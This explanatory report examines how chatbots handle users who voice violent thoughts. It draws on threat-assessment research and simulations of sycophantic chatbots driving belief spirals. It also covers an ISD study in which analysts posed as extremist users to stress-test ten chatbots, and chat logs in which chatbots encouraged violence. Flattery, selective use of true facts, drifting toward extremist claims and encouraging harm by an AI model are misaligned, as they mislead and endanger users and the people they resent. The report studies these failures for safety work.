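Later reviews found that asking about suicide does no measurable harm on average. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, found no significant harmful effect across 13 articles. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who had answered such questions with people who had not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress, but want more trials with a low risk of bias. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*,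 found a small fall in suicidal thoughts (g = −0.13) across 18 studies. But they describe it as a change from before to after, and people who join a study at a low point tend to improve anyway.

A chatbot may have to ask the same person many times. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study in which Laura Hennefield and colleagues questioned 192 children, with an average age of about ten, weekly or monthly for a year. Suicidal thoughts did not rise significantly. Among the children with no history of such thoughts, the odds of a worrying answer rose by 4% with each survey week. That increase fell just short of statistical significance, so a small effect is still possible.

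Averages can also hide people who react badly. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, summarised by Dazzi and colleagues, suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a few patients complained about being questioned so often. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can ever rule out harm to a particular person. That is true whether a listener asks questions or stays silent.

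### From suicide to violence

There is good reason to expect a similar result for violence. A man who has written that he could hit his supervisor has already raised the subject, so asking about it doesn't introduce the idea. But the parallel is imperfect because suicidal thoughts are usually painful, while some people enjoy violent fantasies, as the research on prisoners found. An honest answer could also lead to a police visit, which gives him a reason to lie that is weaker for most suicidal people.

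There is almost no direct evidence on whether asking about violent thoughts affects them. *Exploring the Iatrogenic Effects of Interpersonal Violence Risk Assessment*, an undergraduate honours project at Simon Fraser University in Canada, noted that there was no earlier research on whether assessments of non-sexual violence affect violent thoughts. The project was designed to measure students' mood before and after questions about violence, and its author expected a negligible effect. However, mood is the least serious outcome such questions could affect, and few undergraduates are close to attacking anyone.

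Psychologists have studied a related possibility, the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people whether they will do something makes them slightly more likely to do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues) pooled 116 tests and found a small effect (d = 0.24), which was larger for desirable and less risky behaviour. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) found a smaller effect (g = 0.14), and only 0.07 in the studies with a low risk of bias. Asking about some unhealthy behaviours slightly reduced them. Violence is undesirable and risky, so asking about it should have little effect and might discourage it.

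All this supports asking "Are you thinking of hurting Mark?" but not "How would you do it?", which invites the man to rehearse. Clinicians do sometimes ask for a detailed story. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment* (2025), a meta-analysis of 23 trials with 3,262 participants, linked treatments in which patients told the story of their suicidal crisis to fewer suicide attempts, but found no such link for treatments without this step. *Understanding Violent Behavior in Early Psychosis Through the Fluid Vulnerability Theory* adapted the method to violence by asking patients what they had been doing and thinking before a particular episode. Those questions are about how a past crisis built up, which can help someone recognise the next one, and not about an attack imagined for Friday.

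### Whether people answer truthfully

The wording of a question can greatly affect the answer. In the study of 200 people at high risk of psychosis, according to Columbia Psychiatry, none reported violent thoughts when researchers asked, "have you had thoughts of harming anyone else?" When researchers asked whether they felt out of control of their own ideas or thoughts, 56 described violent ones. Gary Brucato, who led the research, explains that these people experienced the thoughts as intrusive and not their own. Most angry chatbot users don't experience violent thoughts this way, but a few may, and if they answered "no" to the first question, they would be sincere but the answer would be misleading.

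Some people can judge their own risk of violence fairly well. For *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk*, Skeem and colleagues interviewed 86 psychiatric inpatients who also had drug or alcohol problems. Near the end of a long conversation about their lives, tempers and past violence, the patients rated from 0 to 5 how concerned a therapist should be that they might be violent in the next two months. The researchers traced 63 of them after discharge, and ten had been seriously violent. When a violent patient was compared with a non-violent one at random, the violent patient had the higher self-rating 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figures for two brief risk tools were 59% and 66%.

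Even so, the sample was tiny, half of the ten had given themselves a low rating, and only 31% of the patients with a high rating went on to serious violence. Skeem and colleagues also doubt that a stranger could get the same accuracy by asking without the long conversation first. A chatbot that has spent an hour discussing someone's troubles may have some of that rapport, but nobody has shown that people answer it as honestly.

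Asking explicitly still reveals things that a program would miss by reading passively. The program tested in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* judged people's need for help well from general descriptions of how they felt, but it missed much of their suicidality until the researchers added a question about it. A denial is weaker evidence than an admission, however. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* reports that, across 70 studies, 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when asked beforehand.

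### How threat assessors work

Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether a person is moving towards violence and deciding how to intervene. It grew out of the US Secret Service's work on attacks against public figures. Practitioners distinguish making a threat from posing one. A man who shouts "I'll kill you" in a car park has made a threat, but an hour later he usually poses none. Someone who has begun preparing an attack poses a threat even if he has never spoken of it.

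The assessor therefore looks for movement through a series of stages, which *Warning Behaviors* (Sundermier, 2016) lists as grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach (getting past whatever protects the target) and attack. The first two stages take place mostly in the person's head, and very many people reach them. From the third stage onwards, the person takes actions that other people may notice.

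In *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012), the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours that suggest a person's risk is rising now. They described these as acute changes in a pattern of behaviour, in contrast to lasting traits such as a bad temper. One is leakage, in which a would-be attacker tells someone else about a wish or plan to do harm. It differs from a direct threat because the listener is not the target. Meloy and O'Toole examined leakage in detail in *The concept of leakage in threat assessment* (2011). A user who tells a chatbot that he is going to hurt Mark, and means it, is leaking.

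*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of the eight warning behaviors in ordinary people. Its 257 participants, recruited online and nearly all American, said they had threatened someone with violence between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had later used or attempted violence and 124 said they had not.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Later violent | Not violent |
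|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, as a test of one's ability | 62% | 15% |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
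| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Desperation that seems to leave no alternative | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target personally | 83% | 73% |

Direct threats were almost equally common in the two groups, as the distinction between making and posing a threat would suggest. The other behaviours were two to five times as common in the violent group. When Almond and colleagues tested the behaviours together, pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression were the best predictors of violence, each associated with roughly three to four times the odds.

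These differences would probably be less clear in practice. People described their own behaviour years later, when they already knew the outcome. "Violence" included shoving someone or throwing an object. Also, 24 of the 133 reported an attempted or actual homicide, a surprisingly high share for an online panel, which suggests that some answers were careless or invented. The evidence on leakage is also mixed. Almond and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which school shooters and terrorists had leaked no more often than non-attackers.

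### Structured judgement and its accuracy

Assessors using a structured professional judgement tool, such as the HCR-20, work through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence. They decide which factors apply to the person and why they matter, then reach their own judgement rather than simply counting warning behaviours. An actuarial tool uses a set formula to combine the answers into a score.

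The two approaches are about equally accurate, and neither is very good at picking out people who will be violent. The tools are considerably better at identifying those who won't. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* summarises a meta-analysis of 73 samples with 24,827 people. Among people assessed with tools for violent offending, 41% of those classed as high risk went on to offend violently, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

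The evidence is poorer for ideological attacks. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, including one tool built partly on Meloy's eight behaviours. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. The researchers already knew who had attacked, which makes warning signs easy to find. Assessors agreed well in research settings, but in one of the two studies of everyday practice their agreement on some items was only 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

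Many practitioners would answer that a risk assessment should be judged by whether it helps prevent violence, not by how well it predicts it. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Consider When Conducting Violence Risk Assessment* describes the aim as finding the conditions that make violence more or less likely and planning how to change them. By that standard, learning that the warehouse worker will be alone with Mark on Friday is useful even if nobody can say how likely he is to hit Mark, because someone can change the rota.

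### What a clinician asks

A clinician who hears someone describe a violent thought usually covers the topics below. The wording of the questions is only an example, and a good interviewer would spread them through a conversation.

| Topic | Question | Answer that raises concern |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Who is this about, and how do you know them?" | A particular person whom he can easily reach |
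| Alternatives | "What else could you do about it?" | He sees violence as the only solution left |
| Means | "Do you have a weapon, or could you get one?" | He has one at hand, or has been trying to get one |
| Timing | "Is there a time when you think it might happen?" | A date, or an event that will bring them together |
| History | "Have you hurt anyone when you felt like this before?" | He has, in similar circumstances |
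| Reasons not to act | "What has stopped you so far?" | Nothing, or something he has just lost |

No single answer is enough to tell a passing thought from a plan. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Simple Violence Risk Screening* (2026) advises clinicians to worry more when several signs occur together, such as a personal grievance, a justification for violence and growing effort directed at the target. It recommends considering a formal assessment if the person also has mental health problems or access to weapons. The clinical service SMI Adviser says that anyone assessing a threat to others should also ask about suicide. People who expect to die soon are less likely to be deterred by the consequences of violence.

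A clinician can also use the answers to decide what to do next. If he has a weapon, the clinician can ask whether a relative would keep it for a while. If he has held back because of his daughter, the clinician can ask when he will next see her.

### What a chatbot can and cannot know

People tell a chatbot things at length, in private and often while they are still angry, which gives it one advantage over most assessors. Fixation shows in how often a user returns to the same name. Desperation and admiration for earlier attackers can show in the user's language, and the user may also disclose an intent to do harm to the chatbot itself, which is a form of leakage.

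The chatbot can't see what the user does outside the conversation. The three behaviours that predicted violence best in Almond and colleagues' study mostly happen there, so it learns of them only if he mentions them or asks for help with them. It usually can't check whether he has a criminal record, whether there is a gun in the house or whether Mark has already moved to another site. *School threat assessments* describes best practice in schools as a trained team whose members share information from several sources. A teacher may have read a worrying essay, a parent may have seen something in the bedroom and a friend may have heard a joke that sounded partly serious, while the chatbot hears only from the person whose intentions are in doubt.

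For the same reason, it cannot reliably tell fiction or dark humour from intent. "He won't be smiling on Friday" could be a line from a crime novel, a boast before a football match or a warning. A more capable model will read tone and context better, but two people can still type the same words and mean different things. Someone who wants help with an attack can also say that he is writing a thriller. Even the simpler task of recognising violent thoughts in text produces many errors. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, human reviewers confirmed only 82 of 133 flagged messages.

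### Ten attackers among a million users

Suppose that a company has a million users, of whom 10 will attack someone, and runs a test on all their conversations. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the attackers, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. It flags 9 of the 10 attackers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 users, which is about 10,000 people. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

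(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is the share of attackers among all users, here 0.00001. The result is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100.

The test is informative, since a flagged user is 90 times as likely to attack as the average user. But a flagged user's risk is still small, because the average risk is tiny. In a population where violence was common, a much larger share of flagged users would go on to attack.

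| Attackers per million people | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

This is why the 41% achieved by clinical tools does not apply to a chatbot. Clinicians mostly use those tools on offenders and psychiatric patients, among whom violence is far more common than in the public. The assumed test is also more accurate than the self-ratings in Skeem and colleagues' study, which had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 78%. At those rates, a company would flag 5 of the 10 attackers along with about 220,000 other people.

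Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the chatbot only asks each of them a direct question, the harmless ones lose less than a minute. Some will find the question silly or offensive. Others will be in real distress and glad to be asked, and the research on suicide gives little reason to think the question will make them worse.

Calling the police about all of them would be harder to justify. If visits prevented a quarter of the attacks they were meant to stop, officers would have to make about 4,400 visits for each attack prevented. Some visits would frighten people who had done nothing, a few could get someone hurt, and users who heard about them would have good reason to stop confiding.

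Asking first improves these odds. Suppose that 95% of the harmless users give an answer that clears them, while 8 of the 9 attackers do not. About 500 harmless people and 8 attackers remain, so roughly 1 in 64 is now an attacker. The true share is probably lower, because a determined attacker can easily lie. Even 1 in 64 is much too low to justify treating someone as a criminal, but it is high enough to justify a longer conversation and, if the company has human reviewers, a review. A report to the police needs stronger evidence than a flag, such as a named target together with a time and signs of preparation.

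If the chatbot had asked the warehouse worker at 9.31 whether he was thinking of hurting Mark on Friday, he might have written "God, no. I just can't face being alone with him." The chatbot should then have talked with him about the rota. If he had written "I don't know", it should have asked what had stopped him so far and who else could be there. If he had ignored the question and gone back to describing Mark's face, the chatbot would have had a good reason to ask again, although his failure to answer would not have proved anything.

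## Following a grievance over weeks of conversation

In the invented messages about Mark, the warehouse worker moved from anger to rehearsal in 40 minutes, but other users may take weeks. Someone who brings the same grievance to a chatbot every evening for a month could write nothing alarming and still end the month far more certain that a particular person ruined his life on purpose.

Few researchers have followed private grudges in this way, but many more have studied radicalisation, the process by which people come to support or commit violence for a cause. A man who hates his supervisor isn't fighting for a cause, but like many recruits to extremist movements, he has a grievance, someone to blame for it, and perhaps a conversation partner who keeps agreeing with him.

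### Exposure, seeking and contact

Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, pooled 53 studies on how media use relates to radicalisation. They separated radical opinion, meaning support for ideological violence or an intention to use it, from involvement in such violence. The table shows how strongly some media habits correlated with each, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

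| Habit | Correlation with radical opinion | Correlation with radical action |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | Not pooled |
| Time spent online | 0.05 | Not pooled |
| Using discussion forums | 0.17 | Not pooled |
| Feeling attached to an online network | 0.20 | Not pooled |
| Actively seeking or engaging with radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Passively seeing radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |

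A correlation of 0.24 is roughly equivalent to a d of 0.5, a medium effect. Contact with radical material mattered, but general internet use hardly did. The figures give little support to the idea that people who look for such material are in much more danger than people who come across it, because the 95% confidence intervals for radical action overlap a great deal (0.21 to 0.36 for active engagement, 0.12 to 0.33 for passive exposure).

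The experiments found much smaller effects. Across 12 samples with 3,196 people, a single exposure to material that might radicalise someone had an effect size (g) of 0.08 on radical opinion, with a confidence interval that included zero. For people with aggressive personalities, the effect size was 0.13. Only one of the four experimental studies used openly extremist material, a six-minute ISIS propaganda video. The others used material such as news stories and clips from action films.

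The gap between 0.5 and 0.08 has two plausible explanations. First, people who already support violence may choose to watch and read more of this material, or something else, such as low self-control, may lead to both. Nearly all the observational studies measured exposure and opinion at the same time, so they cannot rule this out. Second, the effect of exposure may build up over time, and one video may be too little to show it. The second explanation is the worrying one for chatbots, because a month of conversations is a lot of exposure, and none of these experiments tested anything like it.

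The pooled studies also provide little evidence about private contact between two people. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation, write that one-to-one interactions matter more to radicalisation than broad exposure to extremist content. They base this on an earlier ISD pilot of online counselling, which had no comparison group and so is weak evidence that one matters more than the other. Social learning theory, from criminology, gives a better reason to expect this. As Wolfowicz and colleagues explain, the theory holds that people pick up attitudes most readily from associates they meet often and over a long period, and whose opinion they value. A chatbot that someone talks to every night could easily become such an associate.

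### From radical opinion to radical action

Even a large change in opinion may lead to very little violence. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and people who feel a personal duty to take part at the top. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists.

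McCauley and Moskalenko drew separate pyramids for opinion and action because reaching the top of one does not determine a person's place on the other. They estimate that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. Some people join a violent group for a friend's sake or for excitement and adopt its opinions later.

If 1% of people who think violence is justified act on that opinion, a chatbot that persuaded 1,000 more people of it might lead ten more to act. This estimate assumes that people persuaded by a chatbot are as likely to act as people who reached the same opinion through friends, a movement or personal loss, and nobody knows whether they are. Other risks may also matter more than what someone reads or hears. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (2021), an earlier review by Wolfowicz and three colleagues, found that psychological factors and the usual risk factors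 for crime tended to have the strongest links with radicalisation.

### How five agreeable evenings change a belief

Suppose the warehouse worker thinks there is a 20% chance that Mark is trying to force him out. He describes his suspicion to a chatbot on five evenings, and it agrees each time. He treats each reply as modest evidence, assuming that the chatbot would be 1.5 times as likely to agree if his suspicion were true as if it were false.

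Bayes' rule tells him how to combine these replies. He converts his confidence into odds (20% is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies by 1.5 for each reply, and converts the result back:

0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.90, and 1.90 ÷ (1 + 1.90) ≈ 65%

His confidence rises to 27% after the first evening, then to 36%, 46%, 56% and 65%. It never rises by more than about ten points in one evening, so he may not notice a change. After ten such evenings it would be 94%.

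His arithmetic is correct, but two of his assumptions are wrong. If the chatbot would agree nine times out of ten whether or not Mark was guilty, its agreement is not evidence of Mark's guilt. The ratio should be 1 to 1, and his confidence should stay at 20%. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots often side with users whom other people think are in the wrong, so a chatbot's agreement deserves little weight. He has also counted the same evidence five times. The chatbot knows only what he has told it, and if he told it the same story each evening, the five replies are worth about as much as one. Even if he was right to trust that one reply, his confidence should have risen only to 27%.

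A chatbot that sometimes disagreed would be more useful to him. Suppose it agreed 90% of the time when a suspicion was true and 60% of the time when it was false. It would then really be 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, and only a quarter as likely to disagree (10% against 40%). Its disagreement would cut his confidence from 20% to about 6%.

### Why an ideal reasoner can spiral

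The obvious remedy is to tell people not to trust a flattering chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this remedy and another, making chatbots truthful, in computer simulations. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She is trying to decide between two views, one true and one false, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

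1. The user states an opinion. The surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true view.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents a fact if it has to.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

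A fact with a 60% chance of pointing the right way shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, as each reply did in the warehouse worker's case. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. A user who starts at 50% needs twelve more replies for the false view than against it to become that sure.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of users became very sure of a false view, through bad luck. With one that was always sycophantic, half did. If a user happens to lean one way at first, the chatbot agrees, and she becomes more likely to repeat that view in the next round. The chatbot agrees with either view, so the same process makes other users very sure of the true one. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, such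 spirals into a false view were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

They also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer. So false information alone can cause spirals, and fitting it to the user's last message makes them more common.

Making the sycophantic chatbot truthful reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which true facts to mention. Each of the two facts has only a 40% chance of supporting the false view, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. A chatbot that always picks the more agreeable fact will therefore confirm the false view in most of the rounds in which the user states it. Under these assumptions, once she is more than about 71% sure of the false view, the next reply is more likely than not to make her surer. In the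 warehouse worker's case, a chatbot could truthfully say every night that Mark hadn't even looked at him, and never mention the three other people Mark moved.

Warning the user also helped. In another set of simulations, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. She could not tell which replies were honest, so she gave all of them some weight. At higher rates, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Making a highly sycophantic chatbot somewhat less sycophantic could therefore make it more dangerous to wary users. Some spirals still occurred when a warned user talked to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth. She was worse off with this chatbot than with one that made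 things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

The ideal user in Chandra and colleagues' model reasons better than real people, but she is only partly the best case they take her to be, because the chatbot is her only source of information. The warehouse worker can also look at the rota, talk to the people on his shift or see Mark being decent to somebody, and any of these could change his mind. The model is therefore most relevant to people who have stopped talking to anyone else. It also deals with factual beliefs, and no fact can settle whether Mark deserves to get hurt. But people usually justify revenge by what they think the other person did and why, and a chatbot can strengthen those beliefs.

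### Ten chatbots, ten messages at a time

Some attackers talked to chatbots at length. Dukić and colleagues describe the man who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle after a long attachment to an AI "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app. They say the chatbot never openly advocated terrorism but kept affirming his account of himself. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues from a group of attacks in 2025 and 2026 that people may radicalise while talking to ordinary chatbots that are working as their developers intended. These cases cannot show how often people radicalise this way.

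In ISD's study, published in July 2026, two analysts posed as users and held separate conversations with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, they played a person who was curious or aggrieved (a phase the study calls priming), one who already held extremist views (reinforcement) and one who wanted to act on such views (behavioural escalation). Each conversation began with two set messages and ran to at most ten. The analysts scored each of the roughly 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

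| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies (4 or 5), out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab.ai) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA via Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
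| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, which belongs to a social network popular with the far right, produced three quarters of the high-risk replies. It often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. About one in 30 replies from the other nine systems was high-risk.

The most important result for someone following a grievance is that the average risk score for these nine chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, which together account for about half of the average increase. In some conversations, Nomi first rejected an extremist claim and later adopted it. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.5, ChatGPT's by 0.3 and Grok's by 0.1.

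Dukić and colleagues call Claude the only model that consistently de-escalated, although its score did not change. The score averaged 1.1, already close to the minimum, so it could hardly fall. Claude's replies fit the description, because it recognised the direction a conversation had taken over several messages, said so, and suggested constructive things to do and trusted people the user could talk to.

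Average risk across the nine systems stayed about the same as the user came closer to acting, at 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in reinforcement and 1.7 in behavioural escalation. When a reply challenged the user without offering detailed guidance or resources, the next one still accepted his claims uncritically 27% of the time. That figure rose to 39%, about twice the overall rate, when the previous reply had also been uncritical. This may be partly because agreeing once makes a chatbot more likely to agree again, but some of it must come from differences between systems. Nomi accepted the user's claims in almost half of its replies, so it would often do so twice in a row even if one reply had no effect on the next.

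The high-risk replies mostly concerned beliefs, and more than half endorsed or introduced a conspiracy theory. According to Dukić and colleagues, none of the systems encouraged violence, and even Arya argued strongly against it. However, 29 replies, 26 of them from Arya, encouraged the user to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. RSIS's *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* found a similar split. All the systems in that study rejected jihadism but gave different answers about Islamism, the political ideology. A test that checks only whether a chatbot condemns violence would miss most of what worried the ISD analysts.

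The study has some weaknesses. The analysts gave the companion apps traits such as "edgy" and "judgement-free", which probably made them more agreeable than a default companion. The finding that companions are riskier (2.0 on average against 1.5 for general assistants) also depends on only three products, one of which did better than Gemini. The analysts were free to press harder wherever they found a weakness, so some of the increase over ten messages may reflect their persistence. Real users persist too, but ten messages amount to a single evening of conversation, not weeks. Companies have also released newer models since the study. Because the analysts were pretending, the study can't show whether a real user would have become more extreme.

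### Where harmless venting ends

Scoring such conversations requires deciding what counts as a bad reply, and experts disagree about that. The Christchurch Call Foundation had this problem with Elevate, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that it used on 11 chatbots. The foundation grew out of an agreement that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack online.

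For the test described in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice wrote opening messages based on research into real extremist material. A panel, including people who help others leave extremist movements, checked whether the messages were realistic. A simulated user then talked to each chatbot over several turns, and judges scored the whole conversation. The developers planned to compare AI judges' verdicts with humans' and treat the experts' verdicts as the standard.

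Mackenzie Rice of the foundation explained the scoring in an interview, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). In some scenarios the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making him more extreme. Rice said that most safety work on terrorism had focused on preventing practical help to attackers, such as help with planning, while her team wanted to examine an earlier stage, when someone's motivation is still developing.

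Jankowicz asked Rice where the line is, since some people are only venting and are not on a path to violence. Rice replied that people disagree about what harm looks like at this early stage. The experts the foundation consulted disagreed, and so did the people who scored the conversations. The foundation therefore decided that a chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice accepts that the first version is imperfect, but thinks that avoiding the argument would be more dangerous.

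A majority rule gives a clear score but hides how close the vote was. A conversation that three of five judges fail counts the same as one that all five fail. The close votes are likely to include many conversations in which the user was only venting. Training a chatbot to avoid every narrow failure could make it lecture anyone who complains about politics. But a developer who dismisses the narrow failures as oversensitive might miss a user who is slowly becoming more extreme.

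Distinguishing validation from endorsement settles part of this disagreement. A chatbot can tell a man that his anger at the government makes sense without agreeing that a particular group is behind his troubles. A test can count that reply as acceptable whether or not he is dangerous. It is harder to decide how often the chatbot should challenge him if he keeps blaming the group. One challenge may not be enough if he repeats the claim every night, but if the chatbot rebuts him each time, he will probably find a more agreeable one, and the ISD study shows that one is available.

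### Conversations that weaken a belief

Chatbots can also talk people out of beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it. One group then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. Around a quarter of them no longer leaned towards believing the theory. Belief hardly changed in a comparison group that talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

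The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought people held such beliefs to satisfy emotional needs and would ignore evidence. Later work supported it and narrowed down the cause. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues found the conversations worked just as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. In another 2025 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the chatbot largely lost its effect when instructed not to use facts and evidence.

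Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In early 2026 Costello and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it, and people rated the chatbot that argued for it more favourably. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief. This fits Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which truthfulness reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

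These dialogues are encouraging evidence for cases where a grievance depends on a public claim, such as that migrants or Jews are secretly plotting, because a chatbot can offer facts the person has not seen. They are much weaker evidence for a case like the warehouse worker's. If the conversations work through facts, the chatbot has few to offer him, since there is no public record of why Mark changed the rota. The participants had also volunteered for a study, and the chatbot was instructed to change their minds, which is quite different from a product that people choose because they enjoy talking to it.

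Studies of conversations between people suggest another approach. In field experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman sent canvassers to talk to American voters about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. Canvassers who listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters reduced prejudice slightly, and the effect lasted for months. Canvassers who used only arguments had no such effect. This doesn't quite contradict Costello's results, since prejudice is a feeling about a group and a conspiracy theory is a claim about events. A grudge usually involves both a feeling about people and a claim about what happened.

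*Counter Conversations* (2018) describes the ISD pilot, in which former extremists, survivors of attacks and trained counsellors sent private messages to people who had expressed extremist views on Facebook. Most did not answer. ISD judged that about one in ten of those who kept talking showed signs of a positive effect. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have changed anyway.

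Counsellors have to find such people and persuade them to reply. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism), notes that prevention workers struggle to reach people who rarely attend offline programmes. A chatbot doesn't have this problem with its own users, because they start the conversation and often come back. On the sixth evening, it could ask the warehouse worker what he has learned about Mark since the first, and whether anyone else on the shift sees it the same way. It could also ask him about a time when someone misjudged him, as the canvassers asked voters, though it would have no story of its own to share in return.

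## Checking what a chatbot does when users voice violent thoughts

A developer may train a chatbot to ask questions like these and still not know what it will write when a user talks about hurting somebody. Researchers have checked this by reading real conversations, having newer models answer messages from old conversations, and posing as violent users. Journalists and courts have also documented cases in which a user went on to hurt someone.

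### Reading real conversations

The most detailed evidence from real users comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which draws on the logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages between these people and their chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. An AI model sorted the messages into 28 categories, such as a chatbot discouraging violence. The researchers read every message the model had labelled as a violent or suicidal thought, and kept 82 violent and 69 suicidal ones.

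The table shows how often the chatbot did each of three things within the next three messages. It could do more than one of them, or none.

| What the chatbot did | After a violent thought | After a suicidal thought |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feeling | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the harm | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The chatbots acknowledged suicidal and violent feelings about equally often, but they discouraged suicide more than three times as often as violence, and encouraged violence more than three times as often as suicide. Developers have probably worked harder on how chatbots respond to suicidal users. A violent user also often presents himself as the victim of someone who deserves punishment, which gives a sycophantic chatbot a story to agree with.

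At most one in six of the violent messages got a reply that both acknowledged the feeling and discouraged the act, as the best-supported kind of reply does.

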